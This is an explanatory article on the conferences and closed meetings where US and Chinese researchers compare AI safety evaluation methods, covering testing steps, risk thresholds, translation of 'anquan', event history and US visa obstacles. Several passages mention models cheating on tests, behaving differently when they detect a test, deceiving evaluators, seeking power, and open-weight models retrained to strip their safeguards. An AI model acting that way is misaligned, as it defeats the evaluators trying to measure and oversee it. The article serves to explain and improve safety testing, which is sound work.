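# Conferences and forums where US and Chinese researchers discuss AI safety evaluation

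## What safety evaluation is and where the researchers meet

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. Researchers in the United States and China both run such tests, mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. They compare methods at a few recurring events: the World AI Conference (WAIC), a state-backed conference and trade exhibition in Shanghai; the yearly conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); workshops at the big machine-learning conferences; and invitation-only meetings held around all three.

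US and Chinese researchers have little discussion of safety evaluation through official channels. The main group of government testing bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for people who run evaluations, *Best Practice* (2026), lists ten members, including the United States but not China.

### What the tests measure

Some tests check for dangerous knowledge, such as whether a model can give a user working advice on making a chemical weapon. Others measure autonomous action: the evaluator gives the model tools, such as a web browser and a command line, sets it a long task and watches how far it gets without help. Tests for deception check whether the model misleads its users or the people testing it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported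 research institute, reports tests of models for deception, persuasion, skill at cyberattacks, and self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself.

Evaluators also test separately how well a model resists misuse. A model may know how to make a nerve agent but refuse to explain it, so they try to persuade or trick it into answering and record how often its safeguards hold. How reassuring a good result is depends on how the developer releases the model. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and alter them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a malicious user can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and that one altered copy can then spread to many people. What an open-weight model knows therefore matters more than whether it refuses to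 share it.

### The steps of an evaluation

1. Choose a risk and define it narrowly enough to score. "Cyber risk" is too broad. "Finding a known flaw in a program without seeing its source code" would do.
2. Build the tasks, or pick an existing set. If every model scores near zero or near 100%, the set is useless for comparing them. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score will be too high.
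3. Run the model. The evaluator decides how to word the prompts, how long the model may reason, whether its safeguards are on, and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators usually experiment with these settings to draw out what the model can really do. The International Network wants them to experiment on one part of the questions (70 to 80% as a starting point) and to take the reported score from the rest.
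4. Grade the answers. A program can mark multiple choice. For open answers a second language model often does the marking, and people check a sample of its marks. Someone should also read the transcripts, because models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online, and may behave differently when something in the prompt gives away that this is a test.
5. Compare the score with a risk threshold, a result set in advance at which the developer must act.

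Published guidance covers the last step least. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and as covering the steps from setting objectives to analysing and reporting results. The International Network's guide, from July 2026, does not cover how to interpret results. Developers set most thresholds themselves, in policy documents called safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

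Chinese institutions have also written thresholds. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, use a "red line" to mark an unacceptable outcome and a "yellow line" as an early warning that calls for stronger precautions. They argue that open-weight models need lower thresholds than closed ones because a developer cannot monitor or recall a model after releasing its weights.

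### Why evaluators need to talk: an invented example

Suppose two laboratories ask the same model the same 200 hazardous questions. The first allows one attempt at each question and counts 30 correct answers, or 15%. The second allows ten attempts, counts a question as correct if any attempt is right, and gets 90, or 45%. If both have set their threshold at 40%, only the second reports that the model crossed it.

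Evaluators call the second method pass@10 (or pass@*k*, for *k* attempts). Extra attempts can't lower the score, but it is hard to guess how much they will raise it. If the model had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly on every try, ten tries would give a score of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, about 80%, or roughly 161 questions. The invented figure of 45% is lower because the questions differ in difficulty. The model gets some of them on the third or fourth try and never gets others.

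Neither laboratory has made a mistake. Ten attempts fairly represents an attacker who can check each answer, for example by running a piece of attack code, while one attempt is closer to someone who cannot tell a good recipe from a bad one. But a reader who saw only "15%, threshold not crossed" and "45%, threshold crossed" might well conclude that one of the laboratories was hiding something, probably more readily if one were in Shanghai and the other in San Francisco. A careful report states the number of attempts, but asking the evaluators is often an easier way to learn why they chose that number and what else they tried first.

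Government evaluators already test AI models from other countries. In July 2026, the British and US evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Who does the testing

On the US side, safety teams inside companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models before release. University groups work on evaluation methods. In March 2026, for example, Princeton researchers sent the government their findings on how reliably AI agents perform, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in California, test companies' models from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) questions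 how independent such evaluators can be, because the companies choose who assesses them. The government's own evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

The Chinese side has more institutions with overlapping jobs:

- The Shanghai AI Laboratory both trains large models and evaluates them.
- BAAI, a government-backed research institute in Beijing, also tests models and hosts one of the two main Chinese conferences.
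- Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, writes risk frameworks with Chinese developers and hosts many of the meetings between Chinese and foreign researchers.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions, launched in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the scientist Zeng Yi, built a set of frontier-risk tests that Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *ForesightSafety Bench*.
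- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, works on standards and runs evaluations of its own.

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Members such as CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did the testing. CnAISDA is easy to mistake for China's version of CAISI, and its leaders have presented it as China's AI safety institute. A foreign evaluator who wants to discuss testing metrics such as pass@10 needs to speak to someone from one of those members.

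### Three kinds of venue

| | State-backed conference | Peer-reviewed conference and its workshops | Closed meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | WAIC, BAAI conference | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | Unofficial dialogues, evening sessions beside a conference |
| Who pays | State bodies, sponsors, exhibitors | Attendees' fees and company sponsors | The host or a foundation |
| Who selects the speakers | The organisers and the hosts of each forum | Reviewers choose the papers; workshop organisers invite speakers | The host |
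| What comes out | Speeches, recordings, sometimes a report launched on the day | Papers and many of the talks | A short summary, or nothing |
| What people can say | Whatever they are willing to say in front of officials and the press | Methods and results, open to challenge by specialists | Doubts and unfinished work, without their names attached |

WAIC is enormous, and safety is a small part of it. The notes to an episode of the Sinica Podcast (2026) put attendance that year at some 200,000 tickets and mention robot boxing on the exhibition floor. For most of its history few foreigners came: 

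AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Shanghai conference as almost exclusively domestic before 2025. Speakers there can be blunt about risk, even in public. Singer and colleagues report that in 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, told the audience that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three largest general conferences on machine learning. Their workshops are one- or two-day specialist meetings with their own organisers and usually their own call for papers. A doctoral student in Hefei or Pittsburgh can therefore earn a place on the programme by submitting a paper, even if no forum host has heard of them.

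Closed meetings mostly follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run one of the longest-running US–Chinese series. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it, and the two teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The series covers military AI, so it is more useful as an example of how to hold such talks than as a source on model testing.

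Closed meetings also take place inside the other two kinds of event. NIST reported that CAISI hosted members of the International Network in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, to discuss automated evaluations. On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held an evening session on frontier AI safety for more than 70 people, including members of US and British delegations. The public account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, lists the main speakers and their subjects. For the open discussion, it lists only the topics, which included evaluation methods, so outsiders cannot learn where the participants disagreed.

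### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which can cause confusion even in closed meetings with good interpreters. Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University explains the difference in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same") (Zhao, 2026). Roughly, safety is about a system harming the world around it, and security is about hostile people harming the system. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers understood this as a change of mission, but both words are usually translated into Chinese as *anquan*.

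Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers say they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then slips in a software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the paperwork uses *anquan* for both problems, reviewers may check whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for evidence that the update system can keep attackers out.

For AI models, *anquan* also means political control of content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. The standard lists 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Suppose a Chinese panelist says that a model passed its *anquan* test, meaning that it handled questions about Taiwan as the regulator wants. If the interpreter translates *anquan*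 as "safety", an American evaluator in the audience may think the model will not help anyone build a pathogen.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project piece, thinks Western observers have been too quick to see agreement. Colville cites a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024, which the Carnegie researcher Scott Singer had read as a sign of common ground on catastrophic risk. Both readings have some support, since Singer and colleagues note that Chinese institutions test whether models produce output that the government considers harmful to the national image and whether they help with dangerous chemicals. Usage may also be changing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and information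 control, while Paul Triolo saw more attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control than a year before.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams tried to address the general problem by writing parallel glossaries. In Munich in February 2025 they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list, the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has entries for "loss of control" and "catastrophic risk" but none for "safety" or "security". Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, though existing laws and standards would keep their names. Until that usage becomes common, speakers can avoid most of the confusion by naming the risk they tested for.

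## 2018 to 2024: safety testing enters the Beijing and Shanghai conferences

### How the two conferences began

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces the World AI Conference to industrial policy. In 2017 the Chinese government set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai's leaders wanted much of that industry in their city. The first conference ran from 17 to 19 September 2018. *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), a notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (SHEITC), lists its seven sponsors: the national planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the Chinese academies of sciences and of engineering, and the city government. Xi's letter mentioned security and ethics among the new issues AI would raise.

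On 18 September 2018, participants in a forum dedicated to AI safety released the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development. According to *Security paramount in AI field* (He Wei, 2018), most of the initiative was about privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use. The Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* began its discussion of the forum with leaks of private information by AI systems that need large amounts of data. The initiative's drafters also wanted risk assessment and oversight wherever machines improve or copy themselves, but there were no such systems to test yet because no AI model in 2018 could do either on its own.

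BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, two months after the first WAIC, under the direction of the Beijing city and Haidian district governments (Deng, 2018, *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*). The science ministry, Peking University, Tsinghua University and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi supported it. The state-run newspaper Global Times has called BAAI a private non-profit, which is hard to reconcile with its government backing. Its first conference, in 2019, drew 1,500 people, including more than 100 experts from China, the United States and several other countries. The talks were mostly technical, with some discussion of ethics and governance, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, doubted that BAAI was adding much to leading-edge research but made an exception for its work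 on ethics and safety.

That work included a set of principles from May 2019, with Zeng Yi as lead drafter. BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In 2020 the conference moved online because of the pandemic, and about 150,000 people watched, according to the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020). Safety came up in the plenary discussions that year, but the 19 specialist forums covered topics such as causal inference, healthcare, transport and entrepreneurship, judging from the summary in the Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference* (2020).

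The early conferences covered dangerous AI in documents of principle, as something for researchers to keep in mind, but offered little on how to measure it.

### June 2023: a day on safety in Beijing

The first BAAI conference after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 took place on 9 and 10 June 2023. Its second day included a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the forum, and speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

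Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the programme by speaking to a Chinese audience for the first time and taking questions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then spoke with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who had just left Google to warn about AI, gave the closing speech. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a notice published the day before, also listed Christopher Olah of Anthropic, the writer Brian Christian, Zhang Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI's chair Zhang Hongjiang and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse.

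It is less clear who attended in person. Altman's speech was part of the Asian leg of a world tour, but he gave it by video link, as Zheng reported in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) describes the whole conference as a mix of virtual and in-person, and China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) says that some of the 200 or more scholars and practitioners took part online. The list of American participants therefore overstates how many travelled to Beijing.

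Altman's message was mostly diplomatic. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) quotes his appeal for "international cooperation to build global trust", which cited the UN's nuclear watchdog as a precedent. Altman also wanted researchers to share more technical advances in safety, within the limits of intellectual property. His most technical suggestion was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Evaluators now do a version of this when they use one language model to grade another's answers.

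Russell addressed the problem of testing more directly by comparing large language models to aeroplanes. An engineer can explain how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but Russell said nobody can give a similar explanation for a large language model. He said developers don't know what properties a model has and can't connect those properties to its inner workings, which they don't understand either. (Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) gives his argument in a rough translation.) If he is right, a safety evaluation is a kind of sampling. A tester can put 200 questions to a model and count the bad answers, but has no theory for predicting how it will answer the next one.

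Yao worried more about the owners of AI programs than about the programs themselves. A program that tries to change people's behaviour may be carrying out its owner's intention, hidden somewhere in the code. Yao wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before anyone built AGI and an arms race began. Hinton worried that superintelligent systems would become extremely good at deceiving people and could then get them to do anything. "I can't see how to prevent this from happening," Hinton said. A model that can deceive the public can presumably also deceive the people testing it.

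Two other talks at the conference addressed how to check a system nobody understands. Joseph Sifakis, another winner of the Turing Award, asked how anyone could validate the properties and intentions of AI systems when so few of them are explainable. He called a system explainable if people can describe its behaviour with a model they understand, mathematical or otherwise. Max Tegmark of MIT thought the answer was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes what it does. AI researchers can examine and change every neuron and weight in a network, whereas neuroscientists can record only a few neurons at a time. Tegmark hoped this would let the field go beyond judging whether to trust a system and build systems that come with a guarantee. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was not alarmed. He said that current systems were nowhere near human intelligence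 and that people could control future ones by choosing their objectives well.

BAAI also launched a testing platform that week. FlagEval used 22 datasets and 84,433 questions to score models under three main headings: accuracy, efficiency and robustness. Its designers combined more than 30 abilities with five kinds of task and four groups of metrics, which apparently produced the figure of "over 600 evaluation dimensions" (30 × 5 × 4 = 600). Safety was not a main heading. Many speakers at the conference were worried about dangerous models, but BAAI had not yet connected that concern to its testing platform.

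Zhang Hongjiang told Knight (2023), in *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI*, that BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks, but that there would now "definitely" be more work on alignment. Zhang added that the matter was tricky because smarter models can also be safer. Several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems.

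Other Chinese laboratories were also testing for safety in 2023, but more narrowly. In July a group from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published CValues, a benchmark that scored Chinese-language answers for harmful or risky content. They ran it on ChatGPT and nine Chinese models, and Concordia AI noted that ChatGPT scored as the safest. CValues tested what models were willing to say, but not whether they could help someone build a weapon or act on their own. That question was on the conference programme in Shanghai a year later.

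In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. The institute protested that its research was public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

### July 2024: a session on testing in Shanghai

Concordia AI took the format to other conferences. In December 2023 it chaired a session on frontier AI safety at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised. On 5 July 2024 it hosted a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC.

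Safety had official backing at WAIC by then. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening; six years earlier, as Shanghai's party secretary, he had read out Xi's letter to the first conference. The new party secretary, Chen Jining, who had been mayor of Beijing when BAAI opened, announced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. At Concordia's forum, Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, said Shanghai would explore testing for large models and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules).

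The American speakers that day came from universities, think tanks and industry bodies:

- Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who studies how to attack and defend AI systems
- Mark Nitzberg, who ran Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI
- Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers
- Tino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
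- Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models

Concordia AI (2024) lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a change from Beijing the year before, so Meserole was the closest to a representative of the American laboratories. The Chinese side did include people who ran tests themselves: Wei Kai of CAICT, and Qiao Yu and Shao Jing of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Speakers at the morning's research talks made the case for testing. Song explained how easily an attacker can break the methods used to make models behave well. In the panel that followed, Song, Shao, Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University agreed that the available alignment techniques could not ensure a model's safety. They differed on what to look for first. Yang was concerned about models that copy and improve themselves, a risk that was still hypothetical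 when it was raised in the 2018 initiative. Song wanted to detect early when agents adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, while pursuing an ordinary goal. Zhang argued for detecting harmful behaviour from inside the model, and Shao expected the risks to be worst in specialised fields such as the sciences.

The second session was about testing itself. Meserole gave five pieces of advice, and they hold up well as a checklist:

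1. Allow for prompt sensitivity. A small change of wording can change a model's answer, so one phrasing is not enough.
2. Think carefully about how much of an evaluation to make public. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, but a published one may end up in the next model's training data.
3. Test whole systems as well as models. The same model may be harmless in a chat window and much less so with a web browser and a command line.
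4. Test both ordinary use and deliberate attack.
5. Measure marginal risk, which means what the model adds to what people could already do, for instance with a web search.

Comparing the results with those of people who didn't use the model can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 50 volunteers plan a dangerous procedure with a model's help and 10 of them, or 20%, succeed. If 8 out of another 50 succeed with only a search engine, the success rate is only four percentage points higher with the model, a difference that could easily be chance in a trial of that size. If none of the second group succeed, the same 20% is a serious finding.

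Wei Kai presented CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark and its focus in the second quarter of 2024. The benchmark checked models against red lines and also tested social ethics, so it covered both meanings of *anquan* that foreign visitors tend to confuse. Qiao Yu described datasets for testing models that handle images as well as text. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was also helping to write a standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI, under the Cyber Security Association of China.

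In the discussion afterwards, the panel, which also included Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University and Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, agreed that existing safety evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc. Qiao said that researchers still understood little about the risks of large models and needed more rigorous tools. Wei argued for third-party testers, saying they provide a public good because companies can share the cost of testing. CAICT is such a tester, so Wei had an interest in making this argument. Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary", starting with "red-teaming", which roughly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The statement that a model passed red-teaming means very little if one laboratory uses the word for an afternoon of trick questions and another for a month of work by weapons experts.

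Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, did not accept the framework behind much of this, which governs AI by level of risk. Zhang saw limits in that approach and said that China was following a strategy based on values, which separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones. Frontier evaluations largely address the uncertain future risks, so a government that puts immediate harms first will tend to fund tests of content and discrimination before tests of self-replication.

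The last session was about whether any of this required governments to agree. Cuéllar and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, acknowledged that Washington and Beijing may have expected different things from their official talks on AI. Cuéllar thought both countries would still gain from sharing good practice in evaluation. Sheehan called this approach "safety in parallel": experts within each country work out good practice and compare notes, whether or not their leaders later reach an agreement. The alternative, "safety by agreement", means waiting for national leaders, and Sheehan doubted that they could agree soon. A conference session on testing methods makes much more sense under the parallel approach, because participants can learn better ways to run tests but can't commit their governments to anything.

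### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, closed the forum with the "45-degree law", a slogan the laboratory had started to use for the idea that AI safety should advance in step with AI capability. His colleague Wang Yingchun had explained it earlier in the day as a ratio of about 1:1, intended to keep safety from falling behind in the race to innovate.

The name seems to refer to a line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. On a 45-degree line, safety rises one unit for each unit of capability. A developer whose line is flatter is adding capability faster than safety.

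The picture is easy to remember but hard to turn into a test, partly because the axes have no common unit. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a mathematics exam, up from 60%, and resists 95% of attempts at misuse, up from 75%. Both have gained 20 points, so the developer is on the line. But on a harder exam, the old model might score 5% and the new one 45%. Capability would then have risen by 40 points and safety by 20, so the developer would have broken the law with the same model.

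The second difficulty is that a slope doesn't specify where the line starts. If safety is 30 points behind capability today and the two rise at the same rate, safety will stay 30 points behind. S = C − 30 and S = C both have a slope of 1, and Wang's "hand-in-hand" fits either. Someone who thinks current models are already poorly controlled, as the panel on research did that morning, would want a line steeper than 45 degrees until the gap closed.

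A risk threshold, by contrast, is a test result at which the developer has to act. In the first session, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, had called for thresholds and early-warning systems. The two ideas are compatible, and Zhou's laboratory included thresholds in the risk framework it published a year later.

The slogan is perhaps best understood as a claim about effort. Zhou also spoke of balancing investment between capability and safety, and other speakers proposed figures. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of Baidu, proposed that 10% of AI research and development go to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. Outsiders could check what share of its spending a laboratory devotes to safety more easily than whether it follows a 45-degree line, but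 a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on safety can still release a dangerous model.

### December 2024: a closed workshop in Singapore

On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation held a private workshop in Singapore on some of these questions. The foundation is named after the open-source testing toolkit that Ruimin He had described in Shanghai. More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries took part under the Chatham House Rule. The hosts' readout doesn't name the participants or their countries, and the hosts warn that it reflects some common views and that no participant should be assumed to endorse all of it. It therefore can't show where American and Chinese evaluators disagreed, but it is a good list of what evaluators found difficult at the end of 2024.

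The participants' main practical problem was choosing the right evaluation tool for each risk. They distinguished fixed benchmarks, benchmarks that a tester can customise, red-teaming by people, and red-teaming by AI agents. Each has weaknesses. A fixed benchmark is easy to repeat and gives comparable scores, but it only finds problems its designers thought of. Human red-teamers are more inventive but slow, and two teams will rarely try the same things. The participants wanted evaluators to tell one another which tools had worked for which risks, because published papers seldom include this information.

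They said there was too little research on AI agents and on biological design tools, which are models that help scientists design proteins and other biological material. They also accepted that technical benchmarks alone could not predict how an AI system would affect society, and wanted other kinds of assessment as well. Some of them, though apparently not all, called for early-warning systems, with shared environments for testing models and joint red-teaming exercises.

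The Singapore workshop was more cautious about standards than the public forum in Shanghai, where several speakers had pressed for compatible international testing standards. Participants in Singapore thought formal standards might be premature because the science was still changing, and they preferred to let different approaches develop first. One good reason to wait was that a standard written in 2024 would have fixed methods that the experts in Shanghai had just called insufficient, and companies would then have built their testing around it. But without a standard, two laboratories can go on getting very different scores from the same model because they allow different numbers of attempts.

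To get around this, the participants proposed building things together before standardising them. They thought jointly developed open test suites were especially promising for international work, and they suggested a formal research agenda with prizes for solving particular testing problems. A shared suite lets two laboratories compare results without either government having to adopt the other's rules.

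They agreed more readily on what should follow a test. They thought developers and risk assessors should set clear thresholds, drawing on published research, subject experts and the relevant authorities, and that a developer whose model crosses one should have to respond in proportion to the severity of the result. But the readout gives no numbers and does not specify who decides when the experts and the authorities disagree. The group favoured layering safeguards by training a model to forget dangerous knowledge or refuse requests, then filtering its inputs and outputs. Removing knowledge earlier, during the main training run, is harder because it may damage the model's other abilities.

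Participants did not reach a consensus on how much biology a model should know. A model that knows little biology is safer but less useful to medical researchers. One suggestion was to give users access to the more knowledgeable version after vetting their identity, much as a bank checks its customers. Participants also had no solution for open-weight models, since that kind of access control fails once anyone can download the weights. Someone proposed making such models resistant to retraining for malicious purposes.

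The last topic was how to find out about failures after release. If regulators punish every company that reports a safety incident, companies will stop reporting them. The participants suggested rewarding companies that report, for example with better safety ratings or easier access to capital, and making those that don't report legally liable. They also thought that perceptions of AI risk around the world were "fundamentally compatible", though people who had chosen to attend a safety workshop were likely to think so. They conceded that agreeing on a single list of risks remained difficult.

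### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The other important closed meeting of these years, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has a more senior guest list. Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin founded it in October 2023, four months after Yao and Russell's onstage conversation in Beijing. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, from 18 to 20 October. More than 20 scientists and governance experts came from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, according to Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang Ya-Qin leads. Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng Yi, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark were among those who signed a joint statement at the end.

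The series has held four more meetings since, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. None was in the United States, where visa refusals were making it hard for some Chinese researchers to attend events. The London meeting lasted three days, and the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A photograph in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) shows all four founders at the meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Hinton as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements, but not of the first one.

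Participants in the Singapore workshop compared methods and published a summary without names. The IDAIS dialogues aim to produce a statement with named supporters. Participants spend a few days drafting the text in private, and those who agree with it sign publicly. This makes the meetings good for showing governments that famous scientists from both countries share a concern, but probably less good for working through the details of an evaluation. Besides famous scientists, the names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Hu Naying of CAICT. Both institutions test models themselves.

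## 2018 to 2026: US visa refusals and the choice of conference cities

Unlike the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the large machine-learning conferences regularly meet in the United States. NeurIPS held its main meeting in San Diego in 2025 and has a site in Atlanta in December 2026. According to NeurIPS's *Future Meetings*, it will return to the western United States in 2028. To present a paper at one of those sites, a researcher from Shanghai has to convince a US consular officer to issue a visa before the conference begins.

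### Getting a visa for a week

Conference attendees normally apply for a B visitor visa, which covers business trips and tourism. Several of the best-known US restrictions on Chinese researchers apply only to F visas, for international students, and J visas, for exchange scholars, so they don't affect someone coming for a week to give a talk.

For that person the steps are roughly as follows, going by NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* and the State Department's guidance:

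1. Pay for an in-person registration and generate an invitation letter on the conference website.
2. Fill in the State Department's online application. NeurIPS says that incomplete forms were a common reason for refusals in previous years.
3. Book an interview at a US embassy or consulate. The wait varies a lot. The American Bazaar describes a rule that applicants must do this in their country of nationality or residence, so a researcher in Beijing can't fly to Singapore for a shorter queue.
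4. Attend the interview, with evidence of a plan to go home. NeurIPS suggests a return ticket, proof of funding, and official documents showing a job or a course of study to return to.
5. Get a decision. The officer can only issue the visa or refuse it.
6. Get through the airport. Border officers can question a visitor again, so NeurIPS advises people to carry the same documents on the flight.

Applications most often run into trouble at the fifth step, in one of two ways.

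One ground for refusal is presumed intent to immigrate. The State Department's *Visa Denials* explains that applicants for most temporary visas have to overcome a legal presumption that they mean to stay, by showing strong ties to home such as a job, a house or a family. This is probably easier for a professor of 55 than for a doctoral student of 25, who may have none of these and who works in a field where American companies pay extremely well. A refused student can't appeal. They can apply again, with a new form, fee and interview, but should be able to show that their circumstances have changed significantly. Students' circumstances usually don't change much between an acceptance email in the autumn and a conference in December.

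Visa applicants can also face a security check with no deadline. An officer who wants more information from other sources refuses the application for the time being and sends it to "administrative processing". The State Department's *Administrative Processing Information* gives no standard length for this, and the department's published waiting times exclude it. WashU, a university in St Louis, tells its international students to think of it as a delay pending a security clearance. According to the law-firm blog EB5 Insights, it is particularly common for people in fields on the Technology Alert List, a US government list of sensitive technologies.

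WashU advises applicants to prepare a clear explanation of their research. That is good advice for most scientists, but it might well lengthen the check for a safety evaluator, who would have to explain that they test whether language models can write malware or describe how to make a nerve agent.

These checks became more common for Chinese applicants in 2018. From 11 June, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students and others in some high-technology fields, including robotics and aviation, and sent more of their cases to other agencies for clearance, according to *State Department announces new restrictions on visa validity for some Chinese nationals* (2018) by the immigration law firm BAL. Consular officers already had the discretion to do both, so the department did not have to issue a new regulation. It also did not say how it would apply the policy, so applicants have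 no published text to check before paying for a flight.

### Proclamation 10043

The restriction that Chinese graduate students know best is the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It bars a Chinese citizen from entering the United States if all of these are true:

- The person is coming on an F or J visa to study or do research.
- The study is above undergraduate level.
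- The person has, or has had, a link (a job, a degree, research or current funding) with a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion.

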